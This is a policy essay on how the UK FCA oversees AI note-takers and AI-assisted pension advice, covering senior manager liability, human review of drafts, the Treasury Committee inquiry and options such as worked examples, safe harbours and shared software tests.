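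These minimums can be too short for a complaint. A client generally has six years from the advice to complain, or three years from when she knew or should have known that she had cause to, whichever is later. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6218514*, an ombudsman issued a provisional decision in February 2026 on a fact-find and suitability report from May 2025. In *DRN 5851943*, an ombudsman ruled in July 2025 that a complaint about advice given in 2011 was in time, and an investigator found the advice unsuitable. A client advised at 58 who learns only at 67 that her pension was in the wrong fund could have a valid complaint four years after the firm was free to destroy the file.

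A full review should leave a record of the AI's draft and the reviewer's changes and reasons, which would also show the FCA that someone checked the case properly. If the reviewer changed nothing, a short note of what they compared is better evidence than a log of how long they had the document open. Mills wants firms to be able to reconstruct the basis for an AI answer, which Freshfields, in *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), interprets as an expectation of robust records.

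### When the FCA pursues a senior manager

In November 2026 the FCA reminded firms using AI agents that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026). To hold a manager liable for a bad recommendation under the FCA's *Decision Procedure and Penalties Manual* (2026), the FCA must prove that the firm breached a requirement, that the manager was responsible for managing the activity concerned, and that she failed to take the steps someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid the breach. It will not discipline her merely because something went wrong in her area.

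The FCA compares the senior manager's conduct with what a competent senior manager would have done at that time, in that position, with those responsibilities and in all the circumstances. The manual gives a non-exhaustive list of 18 considerations. Several clearly apply to AI-assisted advice, though the examples of evidence in the table are suggestions and do not come from the FCA.

| Consideration in the manual | Evidence an advice firm could keep |
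|---|---|
| Whether she understood the activity, sought adequate explanations and took expert advice where appropriate | The vendor's answers on omissions; the firm's own tests on recorded meetings |
| Whether she delegated to a competent person and oversaw the work | Reviewers' training, corrections, review times and results on planted errors |
| Whether she monitored the controls and challenged what people told her | Regular comparisons of notes with recordings; minutes of her questions |
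| Whether she dealt with known problems promptly | A dated log of omissions, with the tool's version, her decision and any search of past files |
| Whether she let the business expand without assessing the risks | Her reasons for approving each new use of the tool |

Almost all of this evidence concerns the system of review, so a series of corrected drafts could help the manager much more than a perfect file for one client. The FCA also looks at how the firm worked in practice, using minutes, emails, interviews and telephone recordings. A policy of full review would hurt a manager if the logs showed that reviewers never opened a transcript and she had not noticed.

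The considerations fit software imperfectly. The one on delegation assumes that the manager has handed work to "an appropriate person" with the necessary competence and seniority, and an AI note-taker cannot be such a person. The ones on understanding the business and monitoring its controls fit better. HCR Law asks whether a manager need only understand the general idea of a tool or also its more complex features. The manual partly answers this by criticising managers who fail to seek an adequate explanation of issues outside their expertise. The manager does not need to know how the model works, but does need to ask how often it leaves things out and press for a proper answer. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* advises that lack of access to an explanation is no defence, which would apply even if the vendor refused to give one.

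A manager is in a much worse position if she knew about a problem. JD Supra describes the FCA's case against Mr Prodhan, a senior manager at Sonali Bank's UK business, over its money laundering controls. The bank's internal auditors had found that it had not identified its conduct risks, and the FCA concluded that he had failed to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank identified, documented and mitigated them. The equivalent at an advice firm would be a log that showed the same omission month after month with no decision recorded about it. Not keeping a log would not necessarily protect the manager, because the manual also covers what she should have known.

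Standards will rise as firms learn more about these tools. The FCA has promised not to apply the higher standards retrospectively, which respondents welcomed, according to its *Guidance on the duty of responsibility*. It also will not act against conduct that it considers in line with guidance, or with other material published in support of the Handbook, that was current at the time. The October 2026 examples may well count as such material. A firm that relies on them should keep a dated copy, because the FCA can edit them. But they offer little protection. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that they do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

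The FCA is unlikely to take enforcement action over a single omission. BCLP reports that in December 2025 Nikhil Rathi said the FCA would intervene only over "egregious failures that are not dealt with". A firm that finds a missing withdrawal, compensates the client and searches its other files has dealt with the failure. A firm that keeps using the same software after several such cases is at greater risk, because the manual allows the FCA to act on a number of smaller issues together.

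### When one person fills every role

At a small firm, the adviser who met the client may also be the only reviewer and the accountable senior manager. Much of the manual's list is written for firms where these are different people. An adviser in this position cannot delegate to herself or challenge her own reports, and she has no colleagues whose emails and minutes would later show what she knew.

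The FCA takes the nature, scale and complexity of the business into account, so it should not expect her to run a testing department. But one missed sentence in a transcript could lead to scrutiny of her advice, her review and her management, and because she gave the advice herself, she would find it difficult to say that the problem was hidden from her.

Her best protection is probably an outside check, since seeking independent expert opinion is one of the factors in the manual. A compliance consultancy could compare ten of her AI notes with the recordings every quarter, provided she sends the recordings as well as the finished files. She could also write a short monthly note of the tool's version, how many notes she compared, what was missing and whether she kept using the tool. All of this might take an hour or two a month. Without it, she would have to rely on her own memory to show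 the FCA how carefully she worked.

### Suitable advice and adequate oversight

Suppose a firm tested its note-taker before using it, trains its reviewers and has them compare every AI note with the transcript. The log shows they find most omissions, and the senior manager acts on the patterns. In the 58-year-old's case, the adviser compares the note with the transcript but misses the sentence about £30,000. The advice is unsuitable, and the client should get her £7,500. But the senior manager would have a good defence, because a competent manager could have run the same system and had the same result.

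Now suppose that another firm's adviser signs the same recommendation without opening it, for a client who has £30,000 in a savings account and no other plans for it for the next nine years. The advice is suitable, the client has lost nothing, and a file reviewer would find nothing wrong. The oversight was still worthless, and the FCA could criticise the firm's controls if it found that advisers routinely worked this way.

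The second firm could easily mistake good results for good oversight. In the invented firm where 3% of AI drafts contain a serious error, 97% of clients would receive suitable advice even if nobody reviewed the drafts. A firm can use file ratings to judge how good its advice is, provided the people rating them see the source records. To learn what its own reviewers contribute, it has to look at the errors they caught and missed.

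Addleshaw Goddard gives a harder example. A manager approves an AI tool that tested well, knowing it has limitations nobody can remove. The tool cuts the average wait for a decision from a month to two days and gives 95% of customers the same outcome as before, but fails the other 5% badly. Addleshaw Goddard sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but accepts that the point is arguable.

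Whether oversight was adequate should depend partly on when the firm learned of the failures. At 1,000 cases a year, a 5% failure rate affects fifty clients, all of whom could have valid complaints. Approving the tool on good test results may have been reasonable, but the manager's duty also covers breaches that continue. Once the first few complaints revealed the pattern, a competent manager would restrict the tool or add a check for that kind of case.

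## Why the FCA has not set a standard

Firms mainly find out whether their oversight was adequate when something goes wrong. The FCA could change that by setting a minimum in its rules, such as a requirement to compare the fact-find with the record of the meeting before a client receives AI-assisted advice. It has decided against new rules for AI and has explained why several times. MPs have asked whether government pressure for economic growth also influenced the decision, and the FCA denies that it did.

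### The reasons the FCA gives

The FCA's AI Update of April 2024 explained how existing rules, especially the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime, apply to firms' use of AI. The FCA confirmed in 2025 that it did not plan extra regulations, and repeated this in June 2026. It argues that it can control the risks through its existing rules, which apply whatever technology a firm uses, and by judging firms on the outcomes their customers get.

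Two FCA officials defended the policy before the House of Commons Treasury Committee in October 2025 (*Oral evidence*, 2025). David Geale, who is responsible for payments and digital finance, argued that a regulator will miss things if it gets "too prescriptive" while technology is changing fast. Jessica Rusu said that if the FCA had followed some other countries, it might have written a rule that it would now be thinking of changing. For example, a regulator might have decided that AI should play no part in credit decisions, but she had since seen "many compelling examples" of customers doing better when it did. She did not rule out future regulation.

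Her example is a good argument against banning a use of AI, but a weaker one against requiring checks. A lender that had to check its AI's decisions could still have used AI, and its customers could still have benefited.

Technology neutrality would also allow a standard, because a rule about checking need not mention AI. The FCA could require firms to check every planned withdrawal against what the client said, whether a person or a program wrote up the meeting. It already requires a specialist to give or check advice on pension transfers, whatever tools the firm uses. Neutrality therefore explains the lack of an AI rule but not the lack of a general rule on human checks.

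Judging firms by outcomes works less well for pension advice than for most of retail finance. Geale told MPs that supervisors "are not coders" and would not examine a firm's model. They can ask what the firm expected its product to do, what customers received and what controls it had, and they can watch complaints, Ombudsman cases and sales trends. He accepted that the FCA would not spot a rogue piece of data itself, and said it would expect the firm to find the cause once outcomes looked wrong. This approach could work for a customer service chatbot, whose mistakes can produce complaints within days. In the 58-year-old's case, nothing would look wrong for two years, and perhaps not even then if the market had risen. The "very few" complaints to the Ombudsman about AI could mean firms are using it well, or clients have not yet discovered the mistakes.

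The FCA has some evidence that its existing powers are sufficient. Geale said it had taken enforcement action against a high-cost short-term credit firm that did not adequately understand what its algorithm was doing, and that "I did not understand it" is no defence. The case shows that the FCA can act once harm has appeared. But when John Grady MP asked about AI specifically, Geale was not aware of the FCA having told any firm that its management of AI was inadequate.

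In the FCA's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* (2026), the January paper that launched the Mills Review, Mills wrote only that existing frameworks "mitigate many of the risks associated with AI". According to the paper, the Review would not aim to recommend major changes to regulation or law, because that would be "premature". The finished Review proposed no minimum level of checking, but this is weak evidence that advice firms don't need one, since Mills had largely set the question aside before he began.

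### The Treasury Committee inquiry

The Treasury Committee is a cross-party group of MPs that examines the work of the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA. It opened its inquiry into AI in financial services in February 2025. At the October session, its chair, Dame Meg Hillier, asked the regulators whether they knew what they were looking for or were "waiting for something to go wrong". In its report of 20 January 2026, the Committee criticised all three authorities for taking a "wait and see" approach, which it thought exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm.

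The MPs wanted the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance it expects from senior managers. They also wanted the Bank and the FCA to run stress tests based on AI, and the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties, which would let the regulators oversee the services those companies supply to financial firms.

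The MPs came closest to requesting an oversight standard when they asked about assurance. A full answer would have shown a senior manager roughly how much testing and checking to require before relying on an AI note-taker. But the MPs asked the FCA to explain its existing rules and did not propose a minimum number of checks.

The Treasury Committee published the three authorities' replies on 16 April in its *7th Special Report* (2026). According to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism* (2026), all three rejected the "wait and see" label and said that existing frameworks already apply to AI.

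Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a law-firm blog, summarises what the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA each offered. The Treasury said existing rules require firms to manage the risks of AI, and expected to make its first decisions on critical third parties during 2026. The Bank cited the model risk principles it issued to banks in 2023 and planned to build on them. The FCA cited a year of discussions with firms, its testing services, the 2024 Update and the Mills Review.

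The FCA had clearly been busy, despite the charge of inactivity, but it had done less to meet the request for guidance. A small advice firm that read the 2024 Update and followed the testing programmes would still not have known how much assurance was enough.

The FCA did grant part of the request. In March it promised examples of good and poor practice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that it then ran an online survey asking firms what was working well, where they had difficulty and which topics the examples should cover. It published the examples on 19 October, well before the Committee's deadline, with headings on the subjects the MPs had raised, human oversight and senior managers' reasonable steps. But the MPs had asked for comprehensive guidance, and the examples leave each firm to decide what is proportionate.

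Six days earlier, on 13 October, the Committee had questioned Nikhil Rathi and Rusu again. Legal 500 reports that Rathi did not ask for new powers over AI and said the FCA's priority was to make full use of its existing powers. He thought the boundary of regulation might eventually have to move, because AI tools that give only general information are outside it, and called this a question for society and Parliament. He was talking about chatbots that consumers use on their own, not about how firms check advice. The headline of Investment Week's *Treasury Committee probes FCA leadership on whistleblower enquiry and Palantir relationship* (2026) suggests that other subjects dominated the session. Nine months after the Committee's report, the FCA had not changed its policy, and the MPs seem to have pressed it less on the point.

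### What firms, advisers and consumer groups want

Few of the organisations that have responded publicly want detailed rules. In TheCityUK's *FCA Review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, members including major retail banks, investment platforms, insurers and wealth managers urge the FCA not to write rules for particular technologies. They regard the UK's approach as an advantage over the EU's, which they consider rigid.

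Some of TheCityUK's members want the FCA to publish non-binding examples of how the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime apply to specific uses of AI. Others warn that examples can become checklists that firms feel obliged to follow, and want the FCA to identify a clear problem before it publishes anything. Large firms can afford lawyers to interpret principles, so they have less to gain from examples than a firm of three advisers does.

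TheCityUK also asks supervisors not to expect "zero defects" from AI, and to look instead at governance, remediation and the overall balance of risk and benefit. This is reasonable for judging a firm or its senior managers, but harder to apply to an individual recommendation. The suitability rules protect each client, and the firm's good results with other people do not help the 58-year-old.

Firms told Mills that they wanted clearer guidance on the reasonable steps a senior manager should take. This is narrower than asking for a standard for checking advice, but the two requests are almost the same in a one-person firm, where the senior manager does the checking.

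The Personal Finance Society (PFS), a professional body for financial advisers, responded to the Committee's report within two days. PFS (2026) argued that good governance and processes can deal with the risks "without the need for AI-specific regulation", and pointed to the FCA's rule that firms must take reasonable care to maintain appropriate systems and controls. The PFS also wants the FCA to work with professional bodies and firms on how to measure the effectiveness of AI advice tools, including those that advisers and paraplanners use. This could help advisers more than another statement of principles would, because few can measure a tool's error rate on their own.

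The consumer group Which? (2026) also prefers to judge firms by outcomes, because rules could become obsolete as AI develops. However, it is concerned that a lack of clear prescription could cause confusion, and cites complaints from firms that the Ombudsman had ruled against them when the FCA's intentions were unclear. It wants the FCA to update its guidance more often and to consider issuing urgent guidance when a new product causes harm. In discussing software that detects vulnerable customers, it also warns that staff may stop exercising enough professional judgement.

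The FCA's policy therefore has broad support, including from a group that represents consumers. But these responses covered AI across retail finance, from fraud detection to shopping agents, and none addressed how a firm should review an AI-assisted suitability assessment. They are good evidence that a general AI rulebook would be unpopular, but much weaker evidence that a minimum check for pension advice would be.

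### Objections to a standard

The most common objection to a standard is that it would soon be out of date. This is a convincing argument against any rule that fixes how much work a person must do. If the FCA required advisers to read every AI draft, firms would have to keep paying for that reading even after better software had made errors too rare to justify it.

A rule that requires firms to know how well their AI tools perform would last longer than one written for a particular technology. If firms had to measure how often their AI note-taker omits important facts, they would repeat the measurement with each new model and adjust their checks to the result. The provision that makes firms responsible for automated advice dates from 2017, when such services mostly used fixed questionnaires. It still works for language models because it does not specify the technology.

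Another worry is that firms would do only what a standard required. In the invented firm's 1,000 cases, 30 errors remained with no checking, 12 with draft review and three with full review. Suppose the FCA required firms to read every draft, and every firm doing full review cut back to that level. If a third of firms had previously done no checking and the rest had done full review, the average would be 12 errors per 1,000 cases both before and after the rule. The rule would help clients if more than a third of firms had done no checking, and harm them if fewer had.

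Nobody has published the real proportion. The FCA could also say that meeting the minimum does not guarantee compliance, which would give careful firms a reason to keep doing more. But firms that met the minimum would still not know whether they had done enough, and ending that uncertainty is one of the main reasons for wanting a standard. The FCA would have to choose whether meeting the minimum protects firms or only adds to their duties.

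The best-supported objection is that a required signature can be a formality. The specialist check on pension transfers did not prevent the British Steel cases, in which the FCA estimates nearly half of the advice was unsuitable. Nobody knows how bad the advice would have been without the check, but the cases show that a qualified person's involvement is not enough by itself to ensure suitable advice.

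This objection applies mainly to rules that require approval. The FCA could instead ask reviewers what they compared and changed. A lazy reviewer could invent the answers, but that takes more effort than signing. Results from testing reviewers with planted errors would be harder to fake, but requiring every small firm to plant errors in its own files would be a considerable burden.

The FCA also stressed in its October publication that there is no "one-size-fits-all approach", National Law Review reports. A 45-minute review costs £45 at £60 an hour, which is plainly worthwhile for a recommendation about a £240,000 pension but is nearly a whole month's contribution for someone investing £50 a month. A sole adviser and a bank with its own model-testing team also need different arrangements.

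The FCA could set a minimum level of human oversight for advice on most of a client's retirement savings without setting one for all advice. It requires a specialist for pension transfers because a mistake there can cost someone an income for life, and it did not extend that requirement to other advice. Any such boundary would produce hard cases, and some firms would arrange their advice to fall just outside it.

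### What firms and clients lose without a standard

Principles are expensive for small firms to interpret. If a firm needed 30 hours to read the relevant material, decide on its checks and write them down, it would spend £1,800 at £60 an hour. If each of the roughly 4,100 advice firms that answered the FCA's 2025 survey did the same, they would spend about £7.4 million in total answering much the same question. The 30 hours is a guess, and the total is small compared with the industry's revenue, so cost alone doesn't justify a standard.

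Geale told MPs that the FCA regulates around 50,000 firms and that he could never be confident that all of them fully understood the risks of AI. Small advice firms have little data of their own, so many will probably buy a policy template from a compliance consultancy or copy one from their software vendor. If enough firms do this, the templates will become the standard in practice, although neither the FCA nor consumers will have had a say in them. The October examples for smaller firms should help, but each firm still has to turn them into a routine for checking advice.

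The evidence that uncertainty deters firms from using AI is mixed. According to The Paypers, 86% of the firms in the Bank and FCA's latest survey use it, and Fidelity's figures show rapid growth among advisers, so uncertainty is not stopping most uses. It may deter more ambitious ones, such as software that conducts the whole fact-find. Rusu told MPs that some firms had been reluctant to adopt new technology of any kind. Geale attributed firms' caution to the Senior Managers Regime, under which "somebody is on the hook", and seemed content with that. He has a point, because clients would want a firm to test software before letting it conduct fact-finds. But a firm may also waste money on checks that achieve little, because it can't tell which ones a supervisor would value.

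Clients can lose more than firms do. In the invented example, a client of a firm that does no checking has a 3% chance of getting unsuitable advice, ten times the chance at a firm that does full review. She has the same right to suitable advice at either firm and might pay the same fee. She can't tell which kind of firm she has chosen, because a well-written report looks the same after a careful review as after none. The right to compensation makes up for this difference only for clients who discover the mistake and complain.

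This unevenness existed before AI. Some small firms do not review their initial advice, and nobody has treated that as a reason to prescribe file checks. AI could widen the gap, because an AI note-taker can repeat one fault across hundreds of cases, whereas an adviser's memory lapse usually affects one client. This is the strongest argument for a standard, since clients cannot protect themselves by choosing a firm carefully.

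### Growth, simpler rules and missing evidence

Some likely influences on the policy are inferred from events and are not reasons the FCA has given. The best known is growth. Since 2023 the FCA has had a secondary objective to support the UK economy's international competitiveness and growth, and ministers want the country to adopt AI quickly. Hillier asked the officials whether they felt pressure to regulate lightly or were leaning towards growth. Geale answered "No", and Rusu described the FCA's approach as balanced.

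Geale also said that giving more people advice would be "a positive for growth", provided firms did it safely, and that the FCA wanted to encourage it. A mandatory check would raise the cost of each piece of advice, so the growth objective gives the FCA at least some reason to avoid one. The objective probably reinforces an older preference, since the FCA took a similar position in its 2017 guidance on automated advice and its 2018 review of online services, before the objective existed.

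The FCA is also simplifying its rules. Its December 2026 suitability chapter came out of a consultation that proposed fewer detailed requirements. Adding a prescriptive rule on human checks while removing prescriptive rules on client information would have looked inconsistent, and firms would have objected. The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it. Simplifying the rules need not conflict with requiring human checks, since a firm that spends less time on long questionnaires has more time to compare the note with the transcript.

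A simpler explanation is that the FCA does not know what to require. Without measurements of how often AI omits important facts from advice files and how often reviewers notice, any minimum review time or share of cases to check would be a guess. This is a good reason for caution now, but the FCA could collect the evidence. It has already tested how well members of the public spot errors in algorithmic credit decisions, and could run a similar experiment with advisers and suitability reports.

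### Options between principles and a rule

Worked examples for advice firms would be the easiest step. TheCityUK mentions the ICO's guidance, which applies the law to short scenarios, as a possible model. The FCA could describe a client like the 58-year-old and vary the firm's checks. In one version the adviser reads the draft on the day of the meeting, in another a paraplanner compares the note with the transcript, and in a third the firm relies on the vendor's test results. The FCA would explain which arrangements it would accept and why. If it accepted at least two, firms would be less likely to treat either as compulsory, which should reassure TheCityUK members who fear checklists. The FCA could include such an example in its consultation on case studies for limited scope advice, planned for January 2027.

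Examples also go out of date, and TheCityUK suggests copying Singapore's "living frameworks", which the regulator there updates regularly without creating rigid new obligations. The FCA has moved in this direction, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer quote Rusu as saying that the October publication "is not intended to be static guidance". For emergencies, such as a serious fault in a widely used note-taker, Which? points to section 138L of the Financial Services and Markets Act, which lets the FCA skip its usual consultation in some circumstances. Which? also asks whether the FCA could do this repeatedly without losing legitimacy. The concern is fair, because consultation lets small firms explain what they can't afford.

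A safe harbour would give firms more certainty, because the FCA would treat any firm that met a list of conditions as having complied. An advice firm might have to test its AI note-taker after every update, check planned withdrawals against the client's own words, and keep a log of what its reviewers corrected. The conditions could expire after two years, so that the FCA had to reconsider them as the software improved. The FCA already does something similar for individuals, as it will not discipline a senior manager for conduct in line with its guidance at the time.

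The FCA could not make a safe harbour bind the Ombudsman, so the 58-year-old could still claim her £7,500. This is arguably sensible, because the firm would pay for the mistake but its senior manager would not lose her career over it. The safe harbour would help small firms less, because their owners usually worry as much about compensation and insurance costs as about enforcement. As with any minimum, some firms would do no more than meet its conditions.

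Industry bodies can act without the FCA. According to Legal 500, the banking trade body UK Finance published a report on emerging good practice in AI governance in November 2026, developed with the accountancy firm PwC. A professional body such as the PFS could do the same for suitability assessments. The Ombudsman considers good industry practice when it decides complaints, so such a report could influence its decisions even without the FCA's endorsement.

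A shared test for software would deal with the shortage of evidence more directly. TheCityUK suggests the FCA could bring firms together to develop baseline capability standards for AI models in retail finance, and the PFS wants help measuring advice tools. The FCA's testing service already gives firms synthetic data, such as invented patterns of fraud, so it could also supply invented client meetings. If a panel of advisers listed the important facts in 300 such meetings, a vendor could run its note-taker on them after every update and publish how many facts it missed. One test would serve every firm using the product, whereas a small firm would need years to collect as many cases.

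Vendors could tune their products to pass the test, so the panel would have to keep replacing the meetings. The test would also not measure how well a firm's reviewers work. The FCA does not regulate most software vendors, so it could not easily make them take part, although advice firms could refuse to buy from any that would not publish a result.
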